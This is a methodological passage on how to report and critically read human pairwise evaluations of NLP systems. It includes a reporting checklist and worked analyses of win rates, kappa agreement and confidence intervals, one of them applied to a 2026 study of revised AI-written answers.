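Researchers who want a full standard can use the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a questionnaire about how a study was run, which Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, updated with a better set of questions and a tool for filling it in. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can answer most of an earlier version before the study begins, which also stops them from choosing rules to suit the result. For a pairwise comparison of two systems, this shorter list covers the essentials:

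| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Where the prompts came from, how many there are, and how many pairs each supplied | The win rate applies only to this mix of prompts, and the interval depends on the number of prompts |
| Pairs removed before grading, and the rule for removing them | Removing close pairs widens the lead and raises agreement |
| Model versions, dates, settings and attempts per prompt | Another team can't otherwise produce comparable responses |
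| The instructions in full, with a picture of the screen | "Better" means whatever the graders understood by it |
| Number of graders, expertise, recruitment, pay and any link to the systems | Different people give different labels, and authors who grade their own system have a stake in the result |
| What the software hid, how it ordered A and B, and any test of the blinding | Readers can judge whether reputation or position affected the labels |
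| Labels per pair, who graded what, and how contested pairs got a final label | These rules can change the win rate |
| Excluded graders and labels, with the rule and when the evaluator set it | Exclusions after the results are known can favour one system |
| The table of double labels from before any discussion | Readers can calculate whichever agreement measure they need |
| Wins, ties and losses as counts | Every version of the win rate follows from them |
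| The planned sample size, and an interval that allows for shared prompts and graders | Readers can tell a small difference from an imprecise measurement |
| Accuracy on check items, separately for each system's typical mistakes | Unequal errors can reverse the result |
| Individual labels, responses and the analysis script, where privacy allows | Others can find mistakes and try other rules |

### Judging a thin claim

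Suppose a paper reports only that humans preferred its system, with a kappa of 0.6. If two labels were about equally common, that kappa means the graders agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. It doesn't show how large the lead was or how many pairs were graded. The system could have won 28 of 50 pairs, or 56%, with an interval from 42% to 69%.

The appendix may contain the counts, which let a reader calculate the interval in a minute. A reader can also check whether the authors did the grading, whether they dropped ties or contested pairs, and whether the kappa was calculated from the labels graders gave before discussing them. If none of this information is available, the claim is weak evidence that the system is better and no evidence of how much better.

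Even a more complete report needs careful reading. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing over-explanation in AI-written answers to questions on sites such as Reddit. People preferred the revised answers to real users' answers in 67.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.727. The paper also reports the number of pairs (132), the graders (100 people from a university, who all judged every pair), the random order, the majority rule and a Wilson interval of 59.0% to 74.8%.

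The interval is correctly calculated from 132 pairs rather than 13,200 individual judgments. It assumes that the pairs are independent, but the wider benchmark took four answers from each question. If the human evaluation did the same and the correlation between pairs from the same question was 0.3, the interval would widen to roughly 56% to 78%, still above 50%. The preference over the real answers therefore seems reliable for graders like these.

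The kappa is surprisingly high for a question as personal as which answer the graders would like or endorse. It implies that two graders agreed on about 88% of pairs, more than in nearly all the pairwise studies compared earlier. The individual labels would help explain the high agreement.

The figures are much weaker evidence on whether the new method helped. Unrevised AI answers also beat the real ones, in 60.4% of 134 pairs. The seven-point difference between revised and unrevised answers could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.23), and Zhang and colleagues call the human evaluation supportive but not decisive. To find out whether the revision improves an answer, they would need to show graders the revised and unrevised versions side by side.
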